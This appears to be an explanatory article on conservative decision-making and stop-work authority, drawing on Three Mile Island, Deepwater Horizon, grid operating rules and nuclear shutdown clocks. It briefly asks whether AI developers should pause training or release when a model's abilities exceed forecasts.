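# Conservative decision-making and stop-work authority when a system behaves in ways nobody can explain

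## What conservative decision-making and stop-work authority are, and how they arose

Conservative decision-making and stop-work authority are safety rules for people who run dangerous systems or work near them. Both apply when someone encounters something they cannot explain. For example, a control-room operator might notice that one pressure reading no longer agrees with the others, or a drilling-rig worker might hear an unfamiliar noise from the well. Each has to decide whether to stop before knowing if the cause is harmless, such as a broken gauge, or the start of an accident. Stopping loses time and money right away, while the harm from continuing is only a possibility. Both rules exist to keep people from continuing for that reason alone.

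Conservative decision-making, a term from the nuclear industry, means choosing the action that keeps or restores a safe condition when the facts are uncertain. "Conservative" is used in the engineering sense of leaving a margin for error. Whoever wants to continue must show that continuing is safe, and nobody has to prove danger in order to stop. INSAG's *Key Practical Issues in Strengthening Safety Culture*, a 2002 report by an advisory group to the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, says that staff following this rule check their own understanding, ask for information or advice if they need it, and assume that the worst could happen. The report adds that nuclear plants have to teach these habits because people who work behind layers of well-tested protection easily come to believe that others have already made things safe for them.

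Stop-work authority gives any worker the formal power to halt a task they believe is dangerous, without reprisal. Hurwitz, a lawyer who specializes in offshore energy regulation, calls it universal in the offshore petroleum industry, though its form varies by country.

Conservative decision-making and stop-work authority differ in who acts and on what grounds. Conservative decision-making is a duty of trained operators, who must put the plant in a safe condition when they are unsure, and of their managers, who must back them when they do. Stop-work authority is a right that a contractor's apprentice holds as fully as the site manager does. A worker who uses it needs to believe that there is a danger, and the US rules for offshore rigs and Department of Energy sites refer to imminent or serious hazards. When a system behaves strangely without seeming to threaten anyone, operators therefore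 have enough reason to act under conservative decision-making, but workers may not have grounds to use stop-work authority.

The two concepts overlap somewhat. US offshore rules make stopping work a responsibility as well as a right. INSAG wants every individual or team to stop and review safety before starting a job, and wants employers to praise people who halt work over a reasonable doubt.

### INPO and the nuclear rule

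In the United States, conservative decision-making owes much of its present form to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit that the companies running American reactors set up in 1979 after that March's accident at Three Mile Island. *August 17, 1979 Meeting with Industry Representatives on Establishment of an Institute* (Mattson, 1979), written for the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), records the early plans. Four industry groups had announced on June 28 that they would create a national institute to set "benchmarks for excellence." They hoped to have it running by January 1980 with a staff of about 200, but still had to persuade some 250 utility chief executives that it would be useful.

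According to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, INPO was incorporated before President Carter's commission on the accident released its final report. The dates do not quite fit the usual account, which presents INPO as the industry's response to the commission.

At a public meeting in March 1980, William Lee of Duke Power, INPO's chairman, gave the founders' explanation for creating it. The transcript is in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). Lee said that by April and May of 1979, many in the industry saw that they needed a way to help each other focus on safety. They had "equated safety with compliance with regulation," and the accident taught them otherwise. Lee was an interested party talking to his regulator, so this admission was useful to him, but it explains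 much of what INPO later published. If a plant can stay within every limit in its license and still be heading for trouble, operators need a rule that requires more than staying within those limits.

INPO then had 36 people and a 1980 budget of $11 million. Its president, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral and the first captain of the nuclear submarine *Nautilus*. He told the commissioners that INPO's work would center on regular plant inspections, with teams that included experienced operators on loan from the utilities. According to *Overview of INPO and its programs*, INPO also reviews operating experience from all its members' plants for precursors of accidents and circulates what it finds. INPO is not a regulator, and part of its leverage was to come from insurance. Lee described an arrangement under which INPO would certify which companies were eligible for insurance against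 the cost of replacement power after an accident.

INPO published *Principles for Effective Operational Decision-Making* in December 2001. The following year, the steel head of the reactor vessel at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, was found to be badly degraded. INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture* (2004) cites that case, along with Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, as an example of problems that developed over time while nobody recognized and resolved them. One of its eight principles concerns decisions. INPO's *Traits of a Healthy Nuclear Safety Culture* (2012) adds the 2011 Fukushima accident to the list and reorganizes the material into ten traits. Both documents state, in the same words, that operators have the authority and are expected to put the plant in a safe condition when conditions are unexpected or uncertain. The 2012 text also states explicitly the burden of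 proof that the 2004 text only implies.

Much of the 2012 rewriting concerned vocabulary. INPO had used the terms "principles" and "attributes", while the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had used "components" and "aspects", and according to INPO the two sets of terms confused people at the plants. The NRC's *Safety Culture Policy Statement*, in force since June 2011, lists nine traits of a positive safety culture. Decision-making is the only one of INPO's ten traits without a counterpart on that list. The NRC says its list is not exhaustive, and it sets hard limits on operation through each plant's license. But the stated expectation about how people should make decisions came more from the industry than from its regulator.

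The NRC did more on the freedom to raise safety concerns, which is closer to stop-work authority. Its 1996 policy statement on the subject followed retaliation against whistleblowers at the Millstone plant in Connecticut.

### What a safe condition is in a reactor

Reactor operators often reach a safe condition by shutting the reactor down, but the fuel keeps producing heat from radioactive decay after shutdown.

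A reactor makes heat by fission. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. At steady power, each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Control rods contain a material that absorbs neutrons, such as boron. When operators or an automatic system insert all the rods at once, called a scram or reactor trip, too few neutrons remain to sustain the chain reaction, and it dies away within seconds.

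The heat does not stop with it. The fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive, and they go on decaying and giving off heat whatever the position of the rods. A common approximation, which goes back to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner in the 1940s, gives this decay heat P as a share of the earlier power P0, at t seconds after shutdown, for a reactor that had been running for T seconds:

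P / P0 ≈ 0.066 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

For a reactor that has run for a year, the formula gives about 6 percent of full power one second after the scram, 1 percent after an hour and half a percent after a day. A large power reactor produces around 3,000 megawatts of heat at full power, so a day after shutdown it still produces about 14 megawatts, enough to boil away more than 20 tonnes of water an hour. If pumps do not replace that water, the fuel eventually becomes uncovered, overheats and melts. The reactors operating at Fukushima all shut down as designed when the earthquake struck, but three of them melted because the tsunami then knocked out the power for cooling.

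A safe state is a condition known to be stable and low in risk, to which people can bring the system. For a reactor, it includes inserted control rods, water covering the fuel and a working path for heat to escape. Engineers work out that state, and the steps to reach it, well in advance. Conservative decision-making depends heavily on this preparation, because an operator who doesn't know what is wrong can still know what state to bring the plant to.

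Reaching a safe state is simpler in ordinary work, since for many tasks it means putting down the tool. But leaving a lift half-finished or a valve open can be worse than finishing the job or never starting it. Under the stop-work procedure at SLAC, a Department of Energy physics laboratory in California, a building manager therefore checks that equipment is in a safe state after an imminent-danger stop.

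### How stop-work authority spread

Stop-work authority has no single starting date and no organization like INPO behind it. Hurwitz traces it to general workplace-safety laws that many countries passed in the middle of the 20th century, but the Norwegian and British acts he names date from the 1970s, which would make the idea roughly as old as INPO. Norway gave the power to workers' safety representatives, while the British rules gave it to employees themselves. Canada's labor code let employees refuse to use a machine or work in a place if they had reasonable cause to think it dangerous to themselves or a colleague. These laws mainly protected workers and their colleagues. The later offshore versions also cover harm to the environment and form part of a company's wider plan for managing safety and emergencies.

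In US waters, stop-work authority went from custom to requirement after the *Deepwater Horizon* rig exploded in 2010. The offshore regulator had for years encouraged companies to adopt an industry standard for safety management, and many did so voluntarily. After the explosion, the regulator required every operator on the outer continental shelf to have a safety management program. A second rule, in the Federal Register (2013), required these programs to include stop-work authority. Some commenters asked for stop-work programs to stay voluntary, but the regulator refused.

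In a defense act for fiscal year 2003, Congress told the Department of Energy to write worker-safety regulations for its contractors, which run sites including nuclear weapons plants and national laboratories. The department did so in *Chronic Beryllium Disease Prevention Program; Worker Safety and Health Program* (2006), largely by codifying and strengthening a program it already ran. The current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, protects workers from reprisal when they stop dangerous work. At SLAC, one of the department's sites, the *Stop Work Procedure* (2025) gives every worker in any facility the authority to stop work, and a stop takes precedence over all other priorities.

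The history in construction is harder to trace, and the practice seems to have spread from company to company. By 2000, construction accident researchers were treating a worker's decision to continue after noticing an unsafe condition as a root cause in its own right. In 2015, SHRM, the professional body for human resources managers, reported that stop-work programs were growing at jobsites, and linked this to employers' efforts to involve all their staff in safety and to build several defenses against unsafe acts.

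### What there is to stop in AI development

These rules were not written for artificial intelligence. Whether they apply to it depends partly on what a developer would be stopping, and a developer can halt several stages of building an AI model separately.

Pretraining comes first. The model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Software runs enormous quantities of text and other data through the network and adjusts the weights so that the network gradually gets better at predicting the next fragment of text. This takes weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips, and the developer saves copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Developers do not design the resulting abilities one by one. They can forecast the average prediction error of a large run fairly well from its size, but they are much worse at forecasting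 which skills the model will gain.

The next stage is reinforcement learning. The developer has the model attempt tasks such as fixing software or solving math problems, scores the attempts, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behavior more frequent. Many of these tasks involve tools such as a command line or a web browser, so a model can take actions on real computers while it is still in training.

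Developers evaluate, or test, a model at checkpoints during training and again when it is finished. Some tests measure usefulness. Others look for dangerous abilities, such as finding and exploiting security flaws. Developers compare the results of these with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that a developer's safety policy sets in advance and ties to stronger safeguards.

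Internal use means that the company's own staff use the model, often well before the public sees it and sometimes to help build its successor. Release then makes the model available to outsiders, sometimes to a small group first, through an app or a paid API for other companies' software. A few developers publish the model's weights and cannot recall the copies afterward.

These stages overlap, so the word "pause" is unclear unless someone specifies what has paused. A company can halt a training run while its engineers go on using last week's checkpoint, or delay a release while training continues. A halted run has no equivalent of decay heat, because the weights it leaves behind do nothing until someone runs them. But someone must also stop any copies already running in a test or on an employee's computer.

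At any of these stages, a developer may find that a model can do something the developer had not forecast, or can do it clearly better than forecast. Perhaps nobody is in danger, no threshold has been crossed, and the only problem is that nobody can explain why the forecast was wrong. A reactor operator who saw an unexplained reading would be expected to put the plant in a safe condition before looking for the cause. Should an AI developer pause on the same grounds, and if so, who should have the authority to stop work?

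## Deciding that a reading or a behavior is unexplained

Conservative decision-making starts when someone accepts that a reading or behavior has no explanation yet. People often skip this step. They see a strange number and think of a familiar cause, so the number no longer seems strange and they go back to work.

Before acting, the crew states the result it expects, as a figure or a range. If the actual result doesn't match, the crew treats the mismatch as real until independent evidence confirms a cause. Evidence is independent if it could have counted against the proposed cause and does not rely on the instrument or opinion in dispute. Suppose a technician expects a pump to deliver 100 liters a minute, give or take 5, and the gauge reads 80. The gauge may be broken, which the crew can check with a second meter on the same pipe. The technician's memory that the gauge always reads low is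 not enough, because perhaps nobody ever checked why.

Staff need to settle on an expected figure before they see the result, because afterward they can usually persuade themselves that the result is about right. An AI developer could do the same by writing down the range of scores it expects before testing a new model. INPO calls the underlying habit a questioning attitude. *Safety Culture in the ROP*, an NRC training guide to the agency's inspection program, includes stopping when conditions are uncertain in the same list of expected behaviors.

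Favarò and Saleh (2014), in *Observability-in-Depth*, put the problem in symbols. They call the actual level of hazard in a plant H(t) and the level that operators believe they face Ĥ(t). The gap between them at time t is:

ΔH(t) = H(t) − Ĥ(t)

Operators cannot measure this gap directly because they do not know H(t), but they can see its symptoms, such as two instruments that should agree but don't. The layers of protection in a nuclear plant can also widen the gap. When a backup compensates for a fault, the plant's output still looks normal, so the operators go on believing the plant is healthy while it gradually loses protection.

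### Three Mile Island, 1979

The Unit 2 reactor at Three Mile Island kept its cooling water at about 2,155 pounds per square inch (psi) so that the water stayed liquid at around 600°F. A tank called the pressurizer, which held both water and steam, maintained that pressure. It was supposed to be the only place in the reactor's cooling circuit that held steam.

No instrument measured how much water covered the reactor core. Operators judged it from the water level in the pressurizer. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *An extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), their training taught them to keep watching that level, and that if it was high enough, there was enough water. They were also trained to keep the pressurizer from filling completely, or "going solid," because pressure then becomes hard to control.

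Just after 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose, a relief valve on top of the pressurizer opened, and eight seconds into the accident the reactor scrammed. Up to this point the plant had responded as designed. At 13 seconds, with pressure back down to 2,205 psi, the valve should have closed, but it stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it. A light on the control panel showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off. The operators took this to mean that the valve had shut, but they had no direct indication of its position.

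Forty-eight seconds in, the level in the pressurizer began to rise while the pressure continued to fall. At two minutes the pressure dropped sharply and two emergency pumps started automatically, forcing about 1,000 gallons a minute into the circuit. The level kept rising. About two and a half minutes later, an operator, Edward Frederick, shut off one pump and cut the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that he thought the pumps were adding too much water and would soon fill the system.

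At five and a half minutes the water in the circuit began to boil. Steam pushed water out of the reactor into the pressurizer, so the level there climbed again. The crew took this as more evidence of too much water and began draining some off.

The pressurizer level gauge was working. Physics Today reported soon after the accident that the level reading was probably correct, despite early conjecture that it was wrong. EG&G Idaho, a contractor that studied the question in detail, noted that the measurement came from three independent transmitters and that experiments recreating the accident produced a very similar response. Testing the gauge would have revealed nothing wrong. The crew's mistake was to infer from the high level that the reactor was full, which is true only while there is no steam anywhere else in the circuit.

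The check that would have refuted "too much water" needed two readings that the control room already had, the pressure and the temperature of the coolant. Water at 2,155 psi boils at about 645°F, but at 1,300 psi it boils at about 580°F. Subtracting the coolant's temperature from the boiling point at the current pressure gives the margin before it boils:

margin = T_boil(P) − T_coolant

When the margin reaches zero, steam is forming, and the pressurizer level no longer indicates how much water is in the core. Physics Today argued that falling pressure with a constant coolant temperature, after the emergency pumps had started, should have alerted the operators to a loss of coolant. American plants later installed displays of this margin.

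The crew had other warnings and found reasons to discount them. Under plant procedures, a temperature of 200°F in the drain pipe below the relief valve indicated that the valve was open, and operators were supposed to close a backup valve at 130°F. The shift supervisor remembered readings of around 230°F, and the recorded data reached 285°F. He attributed the heat to the valve's brief opening at the start, and he knew the pipe usually ran hot because of a small leak. Both were reasonable guesses, and the crew could have tested them by closing the backup valve and watching the pressure. At 4:11 a.m. an alarm signaled high water in the sump of the containment building, and by 4:20 instruments showed more neutrons than normal in the core, a further sign of steam there. George Kunder, the plant's head of technical support, arrived at about 4:45 and later said he had never seen the level so high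 with the pressure so low.

Someone closed the backup valve at 6:22 a.m., and the pressure began to rise. Witnesses disagree about whose idea it was. Frederick testified at one point that the crew closed it because they could think of nothing else to try. The damage continued because nobody restored full emergency cooling for almost another hour.

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that the operators' information was so poor that nobody could have expected them to understand the accident. Another sociologist, Andrew Hopkins, disputed this, and Favarò and Saleh partly agree with each. They accept that missing and false information impaired the operators' understanding of the plant, but blame the lack of suitable instruments, which designers can fix. Perrow has a point, because about 100 alarms went off in the control room within minutes, and a stuck valve is hard to diagnose under those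 conditions. But the crew didn't have to diagnose it. They only had to recognize that a rising level and a falling pressure did not fit together, and leave the emergency pumps running until they knew why. The President's Commission concluded that if the crew had not cut the emergency cooling, the core would have escaped damage even with the valve stuck open.

### The Deepwater Horizon pressure test, 2010

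The crew of the *Deepwater Horizon* had more time than the operators at Three Mile Island, and they had a test designed to show whether the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well, in the Gulf of Mexico, would hold back oil and gas. They needed to know this before they left the well. In a negative pressure test, a crew lowers the pressure inside the well by replacing some of the heavy drilling fluid, or mud, with lighter seawater and releasing any remaining pressure. They then close the pipe and watch whether anything comes in. If the well is sound, the pressure stays at zero.

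The fullest account of the test comes from the chief counsel of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. His team worked from recorded pressures, testimony and BP's interview notes. Several of the men who ran the test died that night, and the two BP managers in charge declined to speak to investigators, so the pressure readings are better established than what the men said to each other.

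The crew could read pressure at the top of two pipes. The drill pipe ran down inside the well. The kill line, a narrow pipe, entered the well through the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. A rubber ring in that stack, the annular preventer, closed around the drill pipe and separated the well from the riser, the wide pipe leading up to the rig. With the ring shut and the kill line open, both pipes connected to the same space. In testimony reprinted in *Appendix G*, a file on test protocols from the US offshore safety regulator, BSEE, a witness said that both pipes would show the same pressure.

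Nobody on the rig appears to have calculated what the gauges should show. The first figure needed only simple arithmetic, because a column of fluid adds about 0.052 psi per foot of height for each pound per gallon of density. When the crew closed the ring, the drill pipe pressure should have been about 1,600 psi, the difference in pressure between the heavy fluids in the riser and the seawater in the pipe. The table compares the readings with what a sound, correctly prepared well would have produced.

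| Time (p.m.) | What the crew did | Expected result | Actual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:53 | Closed the ring around the drill pipe | Drill pipe at about 1,600 psi | 2,325 psi |
| 4:55 | Set both pipes to 1,250 psi, then connected them through the well | Both steady at 1,250 psi | Drill pipe rose to 1,400; kill line fell to 645 |
| 4:58 | Released pressure from the drill pipe | 0 psi, with no rise afterward | Fell only to 260, then rose to 1,262 |
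| 5:26 | Tightened the ring, released pressure again | 3 to 5 barrels of fluid; 0 psi, with no rise | 15 barrels; 0 psi, then 773 |
| 5:53 | Released pressure through the kill line | 0 psi, with no rise | 0 psi, then 1,400 over 30 to 40 minutes |
| 6:40 to about 7:45 | Released the kill line's pressure, watched it for 30 minutes | 0 psi on both pipes | Kill line 0; drill pipe 1,400 |

The first two mismatches had a likely harmless cause. To keep the mud and seawater apart, the crew had pumped in 454 barrels of a dense buffer fluid, or spacer, about twice the usual amount. BP had chosen leftover material to avoid shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. The chief counsel's team could find no evidence that anyone had ever used or tested it for this purpose. Some had probably ended up below the ring. The crew also saw fluid dropping in the riser, found that the ring was leaking and tightened it.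 This closed the leak, but the pressure came back. The cement was then the only explanation left for the extra fluid and rising pressure.

The rise to 1,400 psi worried people on the rig floor. Jason Anderson, a drilling supervisor employed by the rig's owner, Transocean, explained it as a "bladder effect," according to BP's interview notes and the testimony of a BP trainee, Lee Lambert. Anderson said heavy mud in the riser was pressing down on the rubber ring, which was passing that pressure into the well and up the drill pipe. "This happens all the time," he reportedly told BP's two managers. The driller agreed that he had seen it before. Transocean has challenged this account, but the chief counsel's team found no evidence that contradicted it.

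Every expert the team consulted said that the bladder effect does not exist, and the crew had reason to doubt it themselves. If pressure from above had caused the reading, releasing the pressure from the pipes would have removed it. The kill line opened into the space below the ring, so if the mud was pushing pressure into that space, the kill line should have shown 1,400 psi as well. It showed zero when the crew tested it. They took this as a pass, although it contradicted both the bladder effect and the idea that the two pipes were measuring the same well.

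The kill line was probably blocked, possibly by the spacer, a valve someone had left closed, or gas hydrates, which are ice-like solids. The crew could have opened the ring, pumped the spacer out of the well and begun again. They could also have called BP's engineers onshore, who often answered such questions. BP's well team leader in Houston later said he would have expected a call with those readings. A calculation would have helped too, since 1,400 psi was roughly the pressure the oil and gas reservoir would produce at the surface with no cement in the well.

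Don Vidrine, a BP manager, said he talked about the 1,400 psi for so long that the rig crew found it funny. He eventually accepted the test, and the crew began to pump out the remaining mud that was holding the well back. Shortly before 9 p.m. he told a BP engineer by phone that problems with the test had been resolved. Oil & Gas Journal's *Several immediate causes contributed to Macondo blowout*, a summary of an investigation report, records that the pressure in the drill pipe climbed after the pumps stopped at 9:08, and that the driller and his supervisor again noticed a difference between the two pipes at 9:30. The well blew out before 10 p.m., and the explosion killed 11 people.

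The chief counsel's team concluded that the people on the rig started by assuming the cement was good, then kept running tests and proposing explanations until they convinced themselves it was. The team recommended a written procedure for every such test, stating the volumes to pump, the pressures and returning fluid to expect, what counts as a pass or a failure, and what to do about an anomalous reading. Neither BP nor Transocean had such a procedure. Both BP managers described success as a matter of "flow or no-flow," a standard that the kill line met even though the pressure in the drill pipe was 1,400 psi.

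### Normalization of deviance

"This happens all the time" can be a bad reason to accept a reading, even when it is true. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which an organization comes to treat an anomaly as routine. She developed it in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in January 1986 after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Deviance here means a departure from what the design predicted, which can happen without anyone breaking a rule.

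The booster's designers had expected that hot gas would not damage the rubber seals in its joints. After early flights, engineers found that the gas had eroded some seals. They investigated, judged that enough of the seal remained to be safe, and approved the next flight. Later flights brought more erosion, and each safe return became part of the argument for accepting it. The expected result shifted from no damage to about as much damage as on the previous flight. NASA and its contractor held formal reviews throughout, and Vaughan's main finding is that the anomaly became acceptable through those reviews.

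NASA lost a second shuttle, *Columbia*, in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam broke off during launch and struck the wing. Falling foam had done minor damage on earlier flights. The NRC, which uses the case to teach its staff about safety culture, notes that managers limited the investigation of this strike because they believed foam was a known issue. It lists as one cause the reliance on past success instead of sound engineering.

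In both accidents above, people discounted a warning sign because it was familiar. At Three Mile Island, the drain pipe had run hot for a long time, so the crew did not react when it ran hotter. A very similar event had also occurred at the Davis-Besse plant 18 months earlier, and relief valves had failed on other reactors by the same manufacturer, but Favarò and Saleh note that managers at Three Mile Island apparently missed these signs. On the *Deepwater Horizon*, experienced men argued that an effect was harmless because they had seen it often. One of BP's managers told investigators that if Anderson had seen it so many times, it must be real.

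Operators have to learn what is normal for their equipment, and they can't treat every warm pipe as an emergency. But a familiar reading is explained only if someone has confirmed its cause. If a maintenance team has found and measured a leak, operators can predict the temperature it should produce and treat a reading well above that as a new mismatch, whereas they could use an assumed leak to explain any temperature. The expected result in the working test should therefore come from a design, a calculation or a confirmed cause. If it comes only from the last reading, the range that operators accept as normal will shift as the fault develops.

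In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse were repairing a nozzle that passed through the reactor vessel's steel head. As they withdrew their machining equipment, the nozzle tipped, which should not happen in sound steel. Staff examined the surrounding metal and found that corrosion had eaten through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless liner to hold in the reactor's pressure. Favarò and Saleh call the discovery fortuitous because nobody had been monitoring the head for this damage, but it also depended on the staff asking why the nozzle had moved.

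### The grid rule on unknown operating states

In the cases so far, people had to judge under pressure whether something was strange enough to count as unexplained. The operators of North America's high-voltage grid had a rule for this. TOP-004-2, an older standard from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes the grid's mandatory standards, defined an unknown operating state as any state for which nobody had determined valid operating limits. If a transmission operator, the organization that runs the lines in a given area, found its system in such a state, it was by definition in an emergency and had 30 minutes to bring the system back within limits already proven reliable.

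The definition made sense because of how operators set those limits. They simulate the network in advance with the expected demand, the available power plants and the lines out for repair, and work out how much power each part can carry without overheating equipment or letting voltage collapse. The limits must also hold if one more line or generator fails, and they are valid only for conditions like those in the study. If three lines go down that nobody had studied together, every gauge may read normal while nobody knows whether the next failure would bring down the region's grid. Under the rule, an operator didn't need to see any sign of danger and only had to check whether a study covered the current state, which is far easier than deciding whether a reading feels wrong.

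NERC later rewrote its operating standards, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approved the new set in *Order No. 817* (2015) as more precise than the old one. The nine new standards NERC submitted include TOP-001-3 but no TOP-004. In NERC's draft *Mapping Document Project 2014-03* (2014), which matched old requirements to new ones, each transmission operator had to perform a real-time assessment at least every 30 minutes. NERC's *Standard TOP-001-3* (2014) defined this as an evaluation, using live data, of the system's existing condition and its potential condition after a further failure.

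The old rule gave operators half an hour to get out of an unstudied state, while the new one requires them to study the system's state at least every half hour. The new rule has a clear advantage because an operator could enter an unknown state without noticing, and the old rule would not help then. In the blackout of August 2003, which cut power to about 50 million people, control-room staff at an Ohio utility did not know for more than an hour that their alarm software had failed, and they believed their lines were in good order.

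Regular assessment makes that kind of ignorance less likely, provided the data and software behind it work. But the drafted requirement to assess every 30 minutes does not itself specify what to do if the assessment fails or gives a result nobody can explain. The old rule covered those cases because any state without valid limits was an emergency, whatever the reason.

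## How a nuclear control room decides to shut down

Under the old grid rule, operators were in an emergency whenever their system was in a state nobody had studied. American reactor operators have a similar rule in their license, along with limits on individual pumps, pressures and temperatures. INPO also expects them, more broadly, to act when they are unsure.

Each shift includes reactor operators, who handle the controls, and senior reactor operators, who direct their work. The NRC examines and licenses both. When something odd happens, the crew checks whether the reactor should already have tripped, whether a procedure requires them to trip it, and whether a deadline in the license has started. If none of these applies, they have to use their own judgment.

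### What INPO's wording changes

Under INPO's wording, operators have the authority to "place the plant in a safe condition" when "faced with unexpected or uncertain conditions", without a diagnosis, a broken limit or a manager's permission. A 1,000-megawatt plant selling power at $40 a megawatt-hour loses about $960,000 in revenue each day it is shut down, so a crew without clear authority would be tempted to wait for someone more senior to make the decision. The NRC's *Safety Culture Common Language* (2014), which gives examples of each INPO trait, describes placing the plant in a safe condition as a responsibility as well as an authority, so an operator who waits too long has failed to do the job.

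The phrase "Individuals stop when faced with uncertain conditions" covers everyone at the plant, including contractors. A technician who gets a strange response from a valve should stop, tell the supervisor and the control room, and resolve the problem before continuing. Stopping a job generally leaves the plant's state unchanged, and only the operators can then decide to change it. In its examples, the NRC also warns staff not to assume that a faulty instrument caused an abnormal reading.

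INPO requires staff to find a proposed action "safe in order to proceed, rather than unsafe in order to stop." If two engineers disagree about whether a vibrating pump will last until the weekend, and neither can prove it, they stop the pump rather than run it until someone proves it dangerous. INPO also prefers "prudent choices over those that are simply allowable," so the license permitting an action is not enough reason to take it.

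Finally, "single-point accountability is maintained for nuclear safety decisions," meaning that one identifiable person makes each decision and answers for it. Otherwise, a group can reach a conclusion that each member assumes someone else has checked. This happened to some extent on the *Deepwater Horizon*, where BP's managers deferred to the drilling crew. The NRC's version adds that the right person at the lowest appropriate level should decide, which in an urgent case means the shift.

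Operators will use this authority only if their managers support it. According to INPO's *Principles for a Strong Nuclear Safety Culture Addendum I* (2009), executives should reinforce the expectation that operators will shut down the reactor when procedures require it, when the safety margin has shrunk unacceptably, or when the reactor's condition is uncertain. Managers should also reward people who stop operations for safety reasons.

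Only statutes, regulations, licenses and orders bind a plant's owner, so this wording is not a legal requirement. NRC staff and the industry agreed on the common language in four public workshops between December 2011 and January 2013, and the NRC published it for information. The NRC planned to use parts of the language in its inspection program, so an inspector may raise a crew's failure to follow it even if the crew has broken no rule.

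Some evidence links these habits to better operation. Power Magazine's *Safety Culture* describes a 2010 survey covering 97 percent of operating American plants, in which plants with lower safety-culture scores tended to have more unplanned scrams. Training quality seemed to account for most of that link. The correlation doesn't show whether good culture prevents scrams or trouble-free plants make their staff feel better about safety, but it counts against the worry that cautious crews will trip their reactors more often.

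### Automatic and manual trips

When there is no time for the crew to decide, the reactor shuts down, or "trips", automatically. Sensors track quantities such as the neutron level in the core, the pressure and flow of the coolant, and the water level in the steam generators. Plants usually have several sensors for each quantity and trip the reactor when at least two show that it has passed a preset value, so that one faulty sensor can't cause or prevent a trip. In a pressurized-water reactor, the trip cuts the current to the magnets that hold up the control rods, which then drop into the core within seconds.

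After Chernobyl, INSAG argued that a plant's automatic system should overrule the operators when safety is seriously threatened, as it does in modern plants. In the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), INSAG noted that the designers of an automatic system have far longer to consider what might go wrong than an operator does during the event. Chernobyl's designers worked at a time when engineers trusted operators more than automatic circuits.

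Operators can trip the reactor by hand with a switch on the control panel. Their procedures require it if a reading has passed a trip value and the reactor is still running, or if the plant loses certain equipment, such as the cooling for its main coolant pumps. They also learn to trip it when a reading is heading for a trip value and they can't turn it around. Afterward they follow an emergency procedure, which starts by checking that the rods are in and the neutron level is falling. A post-trip review comes before any restart.

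A trip is quick and usually safe, but it suddenly strains the plant, and the heat that was going to the turbine must immediately be removed another way. If the problem can wait a few hours, a gradual shutdown is gentler on the equipment and is usually what the license requires.

### Clocks in the technical specifications

A plant's technical specifications list its limiting conditions for operation, which are the minimum equipment and the range of readings needed to run the reactor safely. If the plant doesn't meet one of these conditions, the crew has a set time to fix the problem or shut down. Each plant has its own specifications, usually adapted from the NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications*, which have separate volumes for the main reactor designs.

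Most of these clocks start when the plant loses a backup. Designers assume that an accident might coincide with the failure of any one piece of safety equipment, so they install at least two of whatever is essential. If one of two emergency pumps breaks, the other can still do the job, but it has no backup. The NRC therefore lets the plant keep operating this way only for a limited time, after which it must go to a safer condition.

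The time a crew has to act depends on the problem. Under the NRC's standard text for Westinghouse reactors, a crew has 15 minutes to start adding neutron-absorbing boron if a shut-down reactor is too close to restarting its chain reaction. If a running reactor exceeds the limits that protect its fuel, the crew must bring it back within them and shut it down within an hour. An example in the text allows 7 days to repair one of two pumps.

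The specifications also set a limit that works much like the expected result in the previous section. The core's measured reactivity, which is how far the chain reaction is from exactly sustaining itself, must be within 1 percent of the value engineers predicted. A larger gap means something in the core is not as they thought, even if every other reading looks normal. Staff then have a matter of days to re-examine the core's design and safety analysis and show that the reactor can keep running.

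#### The general shutdown clause

The people who write technical specifications can't anticipate every combination of failures, so limiting condition 3.0.3 applies when the plant is outside a limit and the specifications give no action for the situation. It also applies when the crew has not completed a required action in time. In either case, the crew must shut the plant down in stages. The table gives the NRC's standard deadlines for a Westinghouse pressurized-water reactor, all measured from the same starting point.

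| Deadline | What the crew must have done | Condition of the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Started action to shut down | May still be at full power |
| 7 hours | Reached hot standby | Chain reaction shut down; coolant at 350°F or above |
| 13 hours | Reached hot shutdown | Coolant between 350°F and 200°F |
| 37 hours | Reached cold shutdown | Coolant at 200°F or below |

During the first hour, the crew plans the shutdown and calls the grid dispatcher, who has to find replacement power. Repairs can continue. Over the next six hours, the operators gradually lower the power, take the turbine off line and insert the control rods. By hour 7, each fission must lead on average to fewer than 0.99 further fissions, so the chain reaction can't sustain itself. The coolant is still very hot, and operators remove heat by letting the steam generators make steam.

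Between hours 7 and 13, operators bring the coolant below 350°F, which is cool enough for many plants to start removing decay heat with a separate low-pressure system. Over the final 24 hours, they cool it to 200°F, a little below the boiling point of water in open air. Clause 3.0.3 no longer applies once the reactor is in cold shutdown, although the fuel still needs cooling.

Reaching one stage of shutdown early doesn't shorten the deadlines for later stages. In an example from the NRC's explanation of the clause for another pressurized-water design, a crew reaches hot standby in 2 hours and then has 11 hours to reach hot shutdown, so the 13-hour deadline doesn't change. If finishing a stage early shortened later deadlines, operators would have a reason to go slowly.

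Crews may also call off the shutdown. At Calvert Cliffs, a plant in Maryland, they may do so if the plant is back within the limit, if they have completed the actions for a less serious condition, or if such a condition now applies and the time allowed for its actions has not run out, according to the explanation on the NRC's site.

#### How a clock can be stretched

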